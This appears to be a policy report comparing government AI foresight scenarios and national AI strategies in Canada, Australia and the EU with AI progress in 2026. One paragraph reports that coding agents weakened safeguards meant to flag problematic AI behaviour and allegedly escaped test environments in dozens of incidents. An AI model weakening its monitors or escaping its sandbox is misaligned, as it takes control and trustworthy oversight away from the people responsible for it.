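In one ending, the run brings only small improvements. Share prices collapse, but people keep using cheap, helpful tools. In the other, the new system can work reliably for much longer. A rival soon publishes a comparable model, outsiders remove its safeguards within months, and a wave of automated hacking follows. A government that planned only for the first ending would have treated slow progress as a reason to relax.

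In *Big AI*, by contrast, agents transform whole industries but still need human oversight, and a few companies with enough computing power come to dominate. One ending raises the possibility that those companies become so powerful that even governments cannot challenge them. Both capability and ownership matter in this scenario, whereas the Canadian scenarios mention dependence on a few companies without changing how capable those companies' products are.

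The think tank wrote its scenarios as dated sequences of events, which makes them vivid but also means they can be proved wrong sooner. In *Plateau*, progress has slowed markedly by late 2026 and developers are struggling to fund larger models. This did not happen, but the set also includes the rapid progress that did, so a reader who used all five scenarios would have been better prepared than one who picked the most comfortable.

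### The Ottawa agents of 2030

In *Precarious Precipice*, AI agents in 2030 can do tasks that would take an expert several hours or days. OpenAI was already giving its agents such tasks in 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's research and where they still perform poorly.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded without help an estimated 46% of the time in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Estimated success also ranged by type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

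Better AI may not explain all of the improvement. Researchers may have learned which tasks suit an agent, and if they stopped delegating the hardest ones, the success rate would rise even with the same AI. The results also come from a company whose staff know the tools unusually well.

Another measure points in the same direction. The Government Office for Science cites data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, on the length of programming tasks that the best models can complete in about half of attempts. That length grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. If it doubled only once a year from then on, it would reach 192 hours, or 24 eight-hour working days, by February 2030.

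Test tasks are tidier than real work, so the calculation does not show what agents will do in an office. It does suggest that the AI *Precarious Precipice* describes for 2030 is less capable than the paper's own assumption implies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that progress continues at about the rate of 2022 to 2026, but the tasks they describe for 2030 are close to what agents could sometimes do by late 2026. The main difference is reliability, since OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the tasks in both groups.

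Other parts of the scenario fit 2026 well. In it, AI helps engineers improve AI, but they meet harder obstacles, and experts disagree about whether progress is speeding up. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. OpenAI's researchers still complained about their agents' research judgement.

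*AI Stall*, the lower end of the Ottawa range, now has to start from the AI of 2026 instead of 2025. A stall from that level is still possible, but it would have to begin soon.

### A Canadian workplace and a European peer

In *Automation's ripples and riptides*, a Policy Horizons Canada scenario set around 2035, AI agents take part in most work and people spend tedious hours correcting them. OpenAI's researchers already work somewhat like this. The Rundown AI reported that in October 2026 their agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, and that more than two-thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. Interviewees complained of "AI slop".

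Policy Horizons Canada also anticipated the problem of checking so much work. In its scenario for 2035, a funding body is swamped by thousands of misleading applications written with AI. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. These results still needed checking, though they were far more difficult work than the reviewers in the Canadian scenario seem to face.

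The scenario's assumption that people keep the more important role fits less well. OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said an AI tool had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. An AI company is an unusual case, but its experience may be an early sign of what other workplaces will face.

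The Canadian examples of AI doing something its user never wanted, such as the trade for a pizza coupon, now look mild. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. California sued the company the following month, alleging that agents had escaped from test environments in at least 80 incidents. None of this required AGI, so a scenario about general-purpose AI could have included a serious loss of control without assuming more capable AI.

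The ESPAS date for AI becoming a "peer", towards 2040, now looks late, even if "peer" means an equal. By 2026 AI was already a useful teammate in some workplaces, since researchers were handing whole tasks to it and using its ideas. It is not yet people's equal in all work, because agents still fail at three-quarters of one common type of programming task.

### What forecasters expect now

Forecasts help to judge how much of the plausible future the scenarios cover. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", give one of the most detailed forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially, they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65%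 chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would meet the usual definition of AGI.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's AI was improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. On a simple calculation, AI alone would then bring the rate to 1 + (0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.7 times the historical rate, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November 2026 was below 4% in even their most aggressive model.

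They used several methods to project when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their own model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure. Several of the methods rely on the same few measurements from AI companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

There are other reasons for caution. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress on well-defined tasks may not carry over to research with vague goals. Lifland and colleagues have not worked out why their earlier model was so wrong, and a later forecast could err in the opposite direction. Still, anyone will be able to check their forecast of expert-beating AI at the start of 2028, which makes it more informative than a statement that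 AI may transform society one day.

The foresight exercises have a problem even if these forecasts are much too early. If AI surpasses top experts in 2032 instead of 2027, that would still be three years before the Canadian scenarios take place and eight years before the end of the period the ESPAS report covers. The lower estimate of 35% is also seven times the 5% that Cass-Beggs and da Mota thought enough to justify preparation, and it covers little more than one year, while theirs covers five.

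### How well the ranges hold up

The scenarios are most fairly judged as sets, by whether each set covers both the AI of late 2026 and what informed people expect next. The Ottawa paper and the Brussels scenarios meet this test, since both include slow progress as well as AI that far surpasses people within a few years. However, the Ottawa set skips AGI, an omission that now looks more serious because a government might face AGI as early as 2027.

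The British set covers the right levels of AI ability but may place the highest ones too late. In *Take-Off*, AI outperforms experts at virtually all tasks only from 2029, while Lifland and colleagues think there is about an even chance of this happening before 2028. A department that used *Take-Off* as its most extreme test could overestimate how long it has to prepare. A version that starts two years earlier would be easy to add.

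The EU's 2040 sprint also covers a wide range, from an AI winter to superintelligence, but its scenarios share a single end date, so they give little help with timing. CSIRO's 2016 study holds up well for its age because one of its scenario axes extends to near-total automation.

The other exercises mostly describe a single level of AI capability or don't specify one. Their scenarios could still happen if AI progress slows soon, and they remain useful for subjects such as privacy.

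### Misuse, dependence and uneven adoption

Several teams predicted the effects of AI better than its abilities. Policy Horizons Canada and the Ottawa paper both warned of misuse. The Government Office for Science notes that AI systems crossed important risk thresholds in 2025, when developers found that their systems could substantially increase the risk of severe misuse. It expects serious harm to be possible even if AI improves slowly. Preparing for misuse is therefore a sensible policy in almost any scenario.

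The dependence on AI companies that Policy Horizons Canada imagined is also now visible. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep its best agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. People may answer differently when real colleagues are at stake, but a team that values its AI that highly would have trouble if the supplier raised prices or switched the system off.

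Uneven adoption is the most striking match between the scenarios and AI in late 2026. The Ottawa paper describes companies that adopt AI much faster than others and overtake them, and the British office expects barriers to adoption in every future. OpenAI's figures show a wide gap even within one company. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The higher figure had doubled since September, while the median had risen by 62%. Some of the increase reflects more expensive models, so it does not measure useful work.

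Uneven adoption may also help explain why so many foresight teams considered only AI with modest capabilities. These teams usually talk to people from many parts of society, most of whom know AI as a chatbot or an office tool. A few companies use the most capable systems, sometimes before anyone else can buy them. A team can therefore interview hundreds of people and still miss what AI can do, unless some of them work at those companies.

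## How far the scenarios differ from official AI strategies

The EU's leaders have made bolder predictions about AGI than most of its foresight teams. In April 2025 the European Commission wrote that the next generation of AI models would move towards AGI, and a month later its president expected AI to approach human reasoning by 2026. Canada's national strategy does not mention AGI, and Australia's national plan mentions it once.

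### What the official texts assume

The Government of Canada published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, or *AI for All*, in June 2026. The government writes that "what we are seeing today is only the beginning" and promises to keep updating the strategy because AI is "moving faster than any strategy can anticipate". But the strategy does not describe what AI might be able to do in five or ten years, and most of its aims assume that AI remains a tool. It aims for industrial AI to "augment human expertise rather than displace it", for people to keep oversight of meaningful decisions in public services, and for AI adoption to help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031.

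The Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025) mentions AGI in a passage on international partnerships, which says that national security agencies will work with partners on emerging threats, "such as the future prospect of AI systems achieving Artificial General Intelligence". The plan does not define AGI or suggest when it might arrive, and elsewhere it relies on the OECD's broad definition of AI. The ministers' foreword states as an aim, rather than a prediction, that AI "should enable workers' talents, not replace them". The plan's main remedy for workers who lose their jobs is retraining, which assumes there will be other work to retrain for.

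The government's 2026 reply to a Senate inquiry likens AI to electricity and the internet. It reflects more than one department's view, since DISR consulted many other agencies, including the Department of Defence and the Australian Signals Directorate. The reply also contains the most specific official assumption about jobs in these documents. It cites an analysis by Jobs and Skills Australia, the government's labour market adviser, which found that only 4% of the workforce is in occupations highly exposed to automation (Australian Government, 2026). The agency did not expect the most significant effects on employment for at least a decade.

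That analysis is based on the abilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The best models had become much more capable by the time the government tabled its reply in April 2026. The government acknowledges that the effects are uncertain but does not ask how the estimate would change with a newer model.

Of the main strategies, only the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as something to build. The Commission expects the next generation of models to bring "a leap in capabilities" towards AGI, which it describes as able to handle very complex and diverse tasks, "matching human capabilities". It uses this expectation to justify AI Gigafactories, computing centres with more than 100,000 advanced processors each, compared with up to 25,000 in the largest existing centres in the EU's AI Factories programme. The Commission wants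 to mobilise €20 billion for up to five Gigafactories, and says that moving towards AGI will also require more capital for growing companies.

The EU also has a law, the AI Act of 2024, whose strictest rules for AI models depend on the models' capabilities. These rules apply to companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, mention models that copy themselves and unintended problems of control.

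The AI Act compares a model's abilities with those of the most advanced models rather than a fixed level, so its rules could apply to AGI without an amendment. But they are aimed at the companies that supply the models, and would give a finance ministry no guidance if taxes on wages no longer raised enough revenue.

### Von der Leyen's budget speech

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen (2025), went further than any of these texts. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, given on 20 May 2025, she recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials thought AI would "only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year", meaning 2026.

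Von der Leyen's forecast that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 is hard to score. AI proved new mathematical theorems that year and has arguably approached human reasoning, but agents still fail more than half of the tasks that take a person several hours and have not yet matched people at work. She did not say which abilities she had in mind or where the date came from, and "approach" is weaker than "match", so her sentence is not a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2026.

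The speech is still much bolder than the EU's earlier foresight, which suggested only that AI could become a "peer" towards 2040. The Commission's foresight report, published four months after the speech, gave no date for superintelligence.

Von der Leyen drew a modest conclusion from her forecast, that the next EU budget should be more flexible. Officials had committed 90% of the current budget in advance and could move less than 4% in response to events. She cited AI, along with storms, floods and heatwaves, to show why this was too rigid.

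Flexible funding is a good response to uncertainty because it would help whether AI stalled or reached AGI. However, it is only part of preparing. Officials know roughly what to pay for after a flood because there have been many floods, but they would have no tested plan for spending the money if AI began to replace office workers across Europe.

### Where strategies contradict the scenarios

The table compares what the governments and the Commission assume or propose on the subjects that the scenarios also cover.

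| | Canada | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | No level stated; AI is mostly a tool | Like electricity or the internet; AGI is a "future prospect" | The next models move towards AGI |
| **Time frame** | Targets for 2031 and 2034 | Main effects on jobs at least a decade away | The next generation of models |
| **Loss of control** | Research to keep AI aligned with human interests | A safety institute tests advanced models | Legal duties for companies with the most advanced models |
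| **Jobs** | Up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031 | AI changes tasks more than whole jobs | More AI skills and talent |
| **Foreign firms** | Dependence is a strategic weakness | Foreign investment is welcome, with some screening | Europe needs its own computing power |

The official strategies contradict the scenarios in several places, where a strategy relies on something that does not happen in a scenario or pursues a goal that the paper presenting the scenario advises against. These are not disagreements about what will happen, because a scenario without a probability is not a prediction.

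One difference is between two parts of the Canadian government. In *AI for All*, the Government of Canada aims to help raise GDP by 3% through higher labour productivity. Four months earlier, Policy Horizons Canada had doubted that AI would fix the country's weak productivity, because people would have to check so much of its work. If Policy Horizons Canada is right, the government's promise to keep people in the loop in public services will limit how much time those services can save. A 3% gain may still be possible, since much AI output needs only a quick check, but the strategy does not address the time spent checking.

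Australia's contradiction is about timing. CSIRO's four futures for work are set in 2035, and in two of them machines already do the vast majority of human tasks better than people. If the main effects on jobs are at least ten years away, they will come after that date. CSIRO's 2016 study put 44% of Australian jobs at high risk of automation, 11 times the share in the recent analysis. The two studies measured different things, so the lower figure does not show that the danger has passed. But an employment department using both would get opposite advice about how soon to act.

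In the EU, the disagreement is about whether to pursue AGI at all. The European Commission presents progress towards AGI as part of a global race that Europe can still win. In a 2023 paper for the Commission's research department, Glenn called for a working system of governance before the first AGI existed, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to be able to slow or pause work on it. The Commission's plan commits Europe to joining the race before anyone has agreed on the rules, though the Commission could reply that Europe will have little influence over those rules unless it builds such systems itself.

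### What the strategies leave out

*AI for All* does not cover most of what participants discussed at the Ottawa workshop, although the Privy Council Office co-hosted it. The government does not consider AI that could do most office work, a superintelligence with a single owner, or a system that nobody can switch off. It comes closest to discussing loss of control in a short profile of LawZero, a Montreal non-profit developing AI to oversee other companies' agents. The government writes that LawZero's mission puts Canada at the centre of the effort to keep increasingly capable AI "aligned with human interests". The government also promises $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute and plans to work with leading AI companies against cyber and national security threats.

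The strategy also reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. The government cites this as evidence of low trust in AI, and it wants to raise that trust so that more people will use the technology. It does not discuss whether these Canadians might be right. A year earlier, Policy Horizons Canada had treated warnings about extinction in the same way.

Australia's silence is easier to explain, because its government says the plan is separate from the work of its defence, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Those agencies may have detailed plans for AGI that the public cannot see. But civilian departments would have to deal with many of the consequences, such as lost income tax and more benefit claims, and an intelligence agency's plan would not necessarily help them.

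The civilian plan does allow for unexpected developments. The AI Safety Institute will study what it calls upstream risks, which come from a model's abilities and the way developers build and train it. The government will also consider how its existing crisis management framework should handle harm from AI. These steps are useful, but the plan does not specify what the institute would have to find before ministers changed course.

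In the passages on AGI in its action plan, the European Commission describes the processors, data, energy and capital Europe would need to build it, but does not explain what Europeans would do once they had it. The AI Act covers some of the dangers, but a company could obey every safety rule and still put millions of people out of work.

### Where foresight is just as cautious

Much of the official caution about AGI also appears in the foresight. *AI for All* and the four Policy Horizons Canada scenarios both assume that AI will spread widely, that people will have to check it, and that most jobs will change rather than disappear. The scenarios are more pessimistic about how well this will work, but they do not assume more capable AI.

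In Australia, too, the National AI Plan and the 2023 briefing on AI and public services both focus on trust, human oversight and people whom technology might leave behind. The plan goes slightly further than the briefing on AGI, because it mentions the possibility and makes somebody responsible for it.

Dependence on foreign companies is a concern in both the scenarios and the three governments' strategies, and Canada's strategy covers it in the most detail. The Canadian government worries that another country could restrict or withdraw the systems Canadians rely on, and that dependence on foreign models could give outsiders leverage. According to one estimate in the strategy, Canadian businesses will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030. The partnerships the government is finalising would provide 0.85 gigawatts by then, about 15% of what businesses will need, and could later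 expand to 2.3 gigawatts.

Domestic data centres would protect Canada's data and keep some services running during a dispute. They would not be enough in the Ottawa paper's Hyperpower scenario, where one foreign company or government owns the best system. Canada could own the building and the computers and still need the foreign owner's permission to run the model. The government is partly addressing this by supporting Cohere, a Toronto company that builds its own models, and through an alliance with Germany to share AI models and infrastructure. These efforts might give Canada a usable alternative, though it may not be as good as the best system.

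Australia is more accepting of foreign ownership. Companies have announced plans for data centres there that could exceed A$100 billion, and the government presents this as a success. The government is still considering what role Australian-developed models should play. Participants in the 2023 workshops trusted private companies less.

### Small firms in four futures

Testing one official measure against several scenarios is a good way to find out whether these differences matter. In *AI Preparedness*, Janků, Bogerd and colleagues did this for Europe, testing twenty policy options against five AI futures and considering how urgent, politically feasible and difficult each would be. One option, according to the Centre for Future Generations, is for Europe to develop ways of verifying what others do with AI, such as tracking hardware and keeping records that nobody can secretly alter. *AI for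 All* contains no test of policy options against different futures.

The Canadian government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12% in 2025, with a particular focus on small firms. Only about 8% of small and medium-sized Canadian firms have adopted AI, compared with 26% in Germany. The government has two programmes of $500 million each. One provides loans and other financing through the Business Development Bank of Canada, and the other funds regional agencies that help firms adopt and sell AI. The government also plans an online tool to help owners judge whether they are ready to use AI.

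A hypothetical rental agency in Halifax with eight employees borrows $60,000 for a system that screens tenants, answers their messages and arranges repairs. The two scenarios from Policy Horizons Canada take place around 2035, while the two from the Ottawa paper end in 2030. If adoption rose in a straight line, it would reach about 39% in 2030.

In *Algorithms in the shadows*, AI is everywhere, so Canada probably meets its target. But the systems are unreliable, and the agency's software turns away good tenants, as the landlords' shared system did in the scenario. A large insurer can pay compensation for such mistakes, whereas one lawsuit might ruin a firm of eight people. The loan also gives the owner a reason to keep using the system, because the owner still owes money on it. The measure therefore fails even if Canada meets its target, and public money has helped to pay for a system that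 does harm.

The strategy already includes a partial remedy, a certification programme for trustworthy AI products. The bank could lend only for certified systems and let firms pause repayments if a product lost its certificate. This would help only if certifiers kept checking products after the sale, because a system that works well in a demonstration may work badly with real tenants.

The result is more mixed in *Automation's ripples and riptides*, where businesses keep adopting and abandoning AI. Suppose the agency's system saves 20 hours of writing and scheduling a week but takes 15 hours to check. The five hours gained are useful but may not cover the loan. If a supplier's faulty update then shuts the system down, staff may no longer remember how to arrange repairs by hand. But a former employee could use the same tools to start her own agency, as Makenna did with her business in the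 scenario. The government would do better to count the firms that still use and benefit from AI after two years than the firms that have bought it. It would also do better to pay for training as well as software.

*AI Stall* is the best case for the measure. AI in 2030 is hardly more capable than in 2026, but it is cheaper and more reliable, and the agency can learn to use it without worrying that it will soon be obsolete. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend spreading AI widely in this future. The main risk for the government is paying for adoption that would have happened anyway, since firms may need less help as prices fall. Statistics Canada found that 78% of firms not using AI do not see how it would benefit their products or services. Good advice might help these firms more than a loan. Small firms would also need better cyber defences, because AI helps attackers more than defenders in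 this scenario.

In *Precarious Precipice*, a rental agency could hand over tenant selection, rents, repairs and accounts to AI agents, with the owner stepping in only when something went wrong. Competitors may undercut the agency if it does not do this, but the country risks unforeseen failures and gradual disempowerment if most firms hand over their work in this way.

The 60% adoption target does not help in deciding how much firms should rely on AI, because a firm that uses AI to polish its advertisements counts the same as one run almost entirely by AI. Canada could therefore meet the target safely or dangerously. The target could also make ministers reluctant to accept the international limits on adoption that the Ottawa paper proposes for this future, because stricter limits might make it harder to reach.

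Advice, training and cyber defence help in all four futures, so the government could expand them with little risk. Loans are riskier because they tie a small firm to a product that may prove unreliable or soon become obsolete. The bank could reduce that risk by financing short contracts and requiring borrowers to show that they could run the business for a week without the system. The target needs the most work, and should at least distinguish between firms that use AI for advice and firms that let it act on their behalf.

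All four futures also rest on the assumption that small firms still have something to sell. With AGI that people could direct, landlords might ask their own assistants to find tenants and arrange repairs, and close their accounts with the agency. The agency would then lose its business even though it had adopted AI on time. Neither set includes this case, because Policy Horizons Canada did not imagine AGI and the Ottawa paper went straight from weaker AI to superintelligence. A government that wanted to support small firms in that future might have to help owners close or change their businesses, as well as help them buy AI.

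### An AGI preparedness report for Europe

In December 2025 RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Future Generations assessed the EU's strategies against the possibility of AGI. Their report, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at "most economically useful cognitive work". The researchers reviewed about 300 sources and concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and that Europe was not adequately prepared.

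They judged preparedness in three ways. They asked how well governments understand the most advanced AI, how strong Europe's position in the industry is, and whether its strategies are coherent and well funded. Europe did poorly on all of them:

- European models were 6 to 12 months behind the best, and Europe had about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity.
- The EU's AI Office had €46 million in funding, according to RAND, while the UK's AI Security Institute had £100 million.
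- The EU hoped to mobilise €200 billion for AI, but only about €7 billion of it was new public money.
- Five Gigafactories would have about 500,000 advanced chips in total, while OpenAI alone expected to have well over a million by the end of 2025.

Negele and colleagues also found that responsibility for AI was scattered across the Commission's departments and the member states. Some of the most important decisions, such as those on taxes and parts of the budget, need every country's agreement. Hungary once used this requirement to hold up €18 billion in aid for Ukraine. If AGI required a rapid change to taxes or a large emergency fund, a single government could delay either one.

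Europe has some leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce nearly all advanced AI chips, and American companies want access to Europe's 440 million consumers. But ASML relies on American technology, and Europe relies on the United States for defence and cloud services. Using either advantage in a dispute could therefore hurt Europe.

Much of this evidence is about competitiveness rather than preparedness. Leading the AI industry is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a good plan for mass unemployment. Europe's weak position matters if foreign owners can cut off its access, but more chips would not prepare its welfare systems for mass unemployment. The findings on poor coordination and limited expertise are better evidence that Europe would struggle.

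Negele and colleagues mainly recommend that the Commission's president commission an AGI Preparedness Report. It would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI without losing its independence, how its institutions and societies can cope with rapid change, and how it can help keep the world stable. They want a lead author with political standing and technical credibility, a small expert team, and freedom to reach independent conclusions. They suggest a deadline of about six months and a special presentation to the European Council, where the leaders of the member states meet.

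Negele and colleagues model their proposed report on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Draghi's report had great political influence, but one tracker found that a year later the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations, or 11%. Negele and colleagues still prefer a report to immediate large investments, because AGI would affect many areas of policy at once and mistakes could be very expensive. For example, governments might spend hundreds of billions of euros on data centres and then find that they were no longer needed for AI.

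This is a good argument for studying the largest investments first, but not for delaying everything else. The EU could hire more AI experts and plan for sudden job losses while the author was writing. Speed has also become more important since December 2025, because some forecasters now give AGI a substantial chance of arriving before 2028. Still, under the proposal, someone in power would have asked for the advice and national leaders would have to hear it, which would solve a problem that affected Glenn's paper in 2023.

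### Planning for likely needs

Governments can make a strong case for giving AGI little space in their official strategies. A foresight team loses almost nothing by describing futures that never happen, but a minister who funds preparations for ten futures wastes most of the money if only one occurs. Parliament and auditors will expect evidence that the need is real, and the evidence that small Canadian firms use little AI is much better than the evidence about life with superintelligence. A strategy also needs public support, and voters may reasonably ask why the government is preparing for a speculative danger when hospitals are short of staff.

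The point about waste is especially important for large investments. Negele and colleagues argue that a government may get only a few chances to respond to AGI and could use one up on the wrong technology. A half-built data centre is much harder to change than a set of scenarios, which a foresight team can revise the following year.

However, the strategies already commit money to uncertain futures. Canada's 60% target for AI use by firms is set for 2034, and nobody knows what AI will be like by then or whether that percentage will still mean much. The €20 billion that the EU hopes to mobilise for Gigafactories depends partly on the expectation that AI will move towards AGI. If AGI is likely enough to justify building computing centres, it also makes sense to ask how it would affect taxes and jobs.

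Preparing also need not cost much at first. The $50 million for Canada's AI Safety Institute is one-twentieth of what the government has set aside for the two programmes to spread AI among businesses. Australia is spending A$29.8 million over four years on its institute. Both governments have therefore accepted that some spending on less certain risks is reasonable, but they have not yet connected what the institutes learn to the rest of their plans.

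Canada could make that connection when it next updates *AI for All*. It could state that the adoption target assumes people will still direct and check most of AI's work, and ask the AI Safety Institute to report every six months on whether that remains true. If agents began to complete most week-long office tasks without help, for example, the government would have three months to reconsider the target and its retraining plans. This would cost very little and would not require ministers to predict when AGI will arrive.

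## Whether the foresight work shaped policy

Politicians, academics and security experts have cited the foresight reports on AI, and officials helped to produce several of them, but there is very little published evidence that any of this work changed a government decision. The EU has the clearest routes from foresight into policy, because the Commission requested two pieces of work to inform particular decisions. In Canada, the most direct test is the national strategy of June 2026, *AI for All*, which does not credit the government's own foresight unit.

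### Four grades of influence

Influence can be anything from a passing citation to a new law. Each case below gets the highest of these four grades that its evidence supports:

| Grade | What the evidence shows | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Somebody cites or summarises the work | The writer may have held the same view already |
| Use in debate | Somebody relies on it to argue for a policy, for example in a consultation or in Parliament | The argument may have persuaded nobody |
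| Official use | Officials take it into their own analysis, advice or planning | Ministers may ignore the advice |
| Changed decision | The government decides differently because of it | Nobody can observe what the government would have done otherwise |

The best evidence that foresight work changed a decision would be a paper trail, such as a draft budget from before a stress test, the budget ministers approved afterwards and a memo explaining the difference. A large amount of weaker evidence is no substitute. Extensive press coverage of a report shows that journalists found it interesting, but not whether it stopped a minister from buying the wrong system, which a single internal memo could show.

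### Timing, resemblance and secrecy

In a summary for the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory, Amell (2025) discusses the first AI report from Policy Horizons Canada, dated 10 February 2025, alongside several Canadian spending announcements on cybersecurity. Global Affairs Canada announced $1.8 million for a digital security project two days after the report's date. Two larger sums came earlier, with $22.8 million for 37 cybersecurity projects announced in October 2024 and $10 million for a New Brunswick centre on tracing cyberattacks announced that December. The report and the announcements all came within a few months, but Amell does not suggest that the report caused any of the spending.

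Resemblance between a strategy and an earlier foresight report is better evidence of influence than timing, but only when the idea they share is unusual. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a strategy's writers used a report, and then sees that the strategy promises stronger privacy law. If 95% of writers who had used the report would make that promise, and 90% of writers who hadn't would make it too, the chance that these writers used it rises only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If the strategy instead contains an idea that 20% of the report's users would include and 1% of other writers would, the chance rises to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%.

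Policy Horizons Canada has raised a few unusual ideas, including criminals' "shell agents" and a child's "data shadow". Neither phrase appears in *AI for All*. The strategy does promise to protect children's data, a theme the foresight reports share, but almost any government writing about AI in 2026 would have promised that. The missing phrases are only weak evidence against influence, since officials tend to drop vivid language when they borrow an idea.

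Secrecy can lead readers to underestimate the foresight work's influence. The Privy Council Office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023) became public only through an inquiry. If it led to a briefing for ministers or changed what intelligence analysts watched for, the evidence may still be secret. Evidence of the Ottawa workshop's influence may also be hidden, because participants could not reveal who said what.

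Hidden influence is possible in almost every case, so the possibility alone cannot raise a grade. If public documents don't mention work aimed at security agencies, the question of influence stays open. A lack of mentions is stronger evidence against influence for a report on jobs or public services, because civilian departments can usually cite such a report freely.

### What evaluations of foresight have found

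This lack of evidence is normal for foresight on any subject. The School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), which the British government commissioned, compares eight countries and notes that evidence on the impact of foresight is limited. Policymakers told the interviewers that they valued foresight, but specific policy changes were much harder to trace to specific pieces of work. One reason is that the benefits of thinking about the long term tend to come well after a project ends.

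The School of International Futures cites Singapore as an encouraging example because it has a long tradition of foresight and recovered from the global financial crisis faster and more fully than other countries. Here too, the timing alone doesn't show that foresight caused the recovery. Singapore also had large financial reserves, which would have helped with or without foresight.

Many foresight exercises had identified pandemics as a major danger before COVID-19, but governments did not act on the warnings or keep paying attention to them. A foresight unit can therefore be right about a danger and still have little effect. Adding an AGI scenario would have improved the Canadian or Australian scenario sets, but it would not have guaranteed that any department prepared for AGI.

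The distance between foresight and action is known as the "impact gap". In *Supporting decision making with strategic foresight*, a working paper for the OECD, Monteiro and Dal Borgo (2023) argue that governments lack "the use of foresight" more than they lack useful foresight. They list several causes, including short-term thinking, departments that work in isolation, a lack of specialised skills, and reports that arrive too late or are hard for decision makers to use. Governments also seldom evaluate the results. The OECD's *Assessing the anticipatory innovation governance context in Lithuania, Italy, and Malta* also describes isolated departments and weak evaluation. *Institutionalizing Foresight* (2026), from UNPOG, a United Nations office on public governance, finds that most foresight units worldwide remain isolated from the main decisions of government.

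Even when policy resembles an earlier foresight report, it can be hard to tell whether the report influenced it. Spain's foresight office spent more than a year and held over forty workshops to produce *Spain 2050*, and the prime minister's office sent printed copies to more than 300 senior officials. The country's legislative agenda later included approaches similar to those in the report. According to Monteiro and Dal Borgo, the foresight office attributes this to its work with every cabinet office and with outside experts. But the cabinet offices may also have put their existing plans into the report, which would explain some of the similarity.

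Lithuania has made the influence of its foresight work easier to trace. Its analysis centre, STRATA, discussed drafts of *Lithuania 2050* with Parliament and reported interim results to a council that meets quarterly and advises the prime minister. This process leaves dated documents that an outsider could compare, though it does not ensure that anyone follows the advice.

Foresight practitioners have long known about these difficulties. In *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making*, Havas, Schartinger and Weber (2010) warned that exaggerated hopes for foresight would end in disappointment. Havas and Weber later helped write the chapter on AGI and other disruptions in the Commission's 2023 study for Horizon Europe.

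### Two verdicts on Canada

Experts disagree about how much influence Canada's foresight has. The School of International Futures gave the country its highest mark, five, for impact across government. It described Policy Horizons Canada as resilient, with support from senior officials and a link to mainstream policy through the Privy Council Office. Sustainable Governance Indicators reports that the government "lacks official strategic foresight mechanisms" and that many decisions follow short-term electoral goals.

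The two assessments probably measure different things. A country can have an active, well-connected unit while its prime minister decides without consulting it. The School of International Futures also earns its income from foresight work, so it has some reason to see value in it. It made its assessment in 2021, before any of the unit's recent AI reports.

Policy Horizons Canada gauges its influence by asking its steering committee and its users in other departments how they value the work, and by looking at how many requests it receives and what they are about. These are sensible measures for a service that depends on demand, but a deputy minister can value a report and request another without changing any decision.

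The unit's training may matter more than its reports. At the Privy Council Office's request, it began a ten-month programme in 2017 for about 80 early-career public servants. Nine years later, some of them could be advising on AI. A survey of former participants might reveal what they learned, which a search for citations would not.

### *AI for All* and its sources

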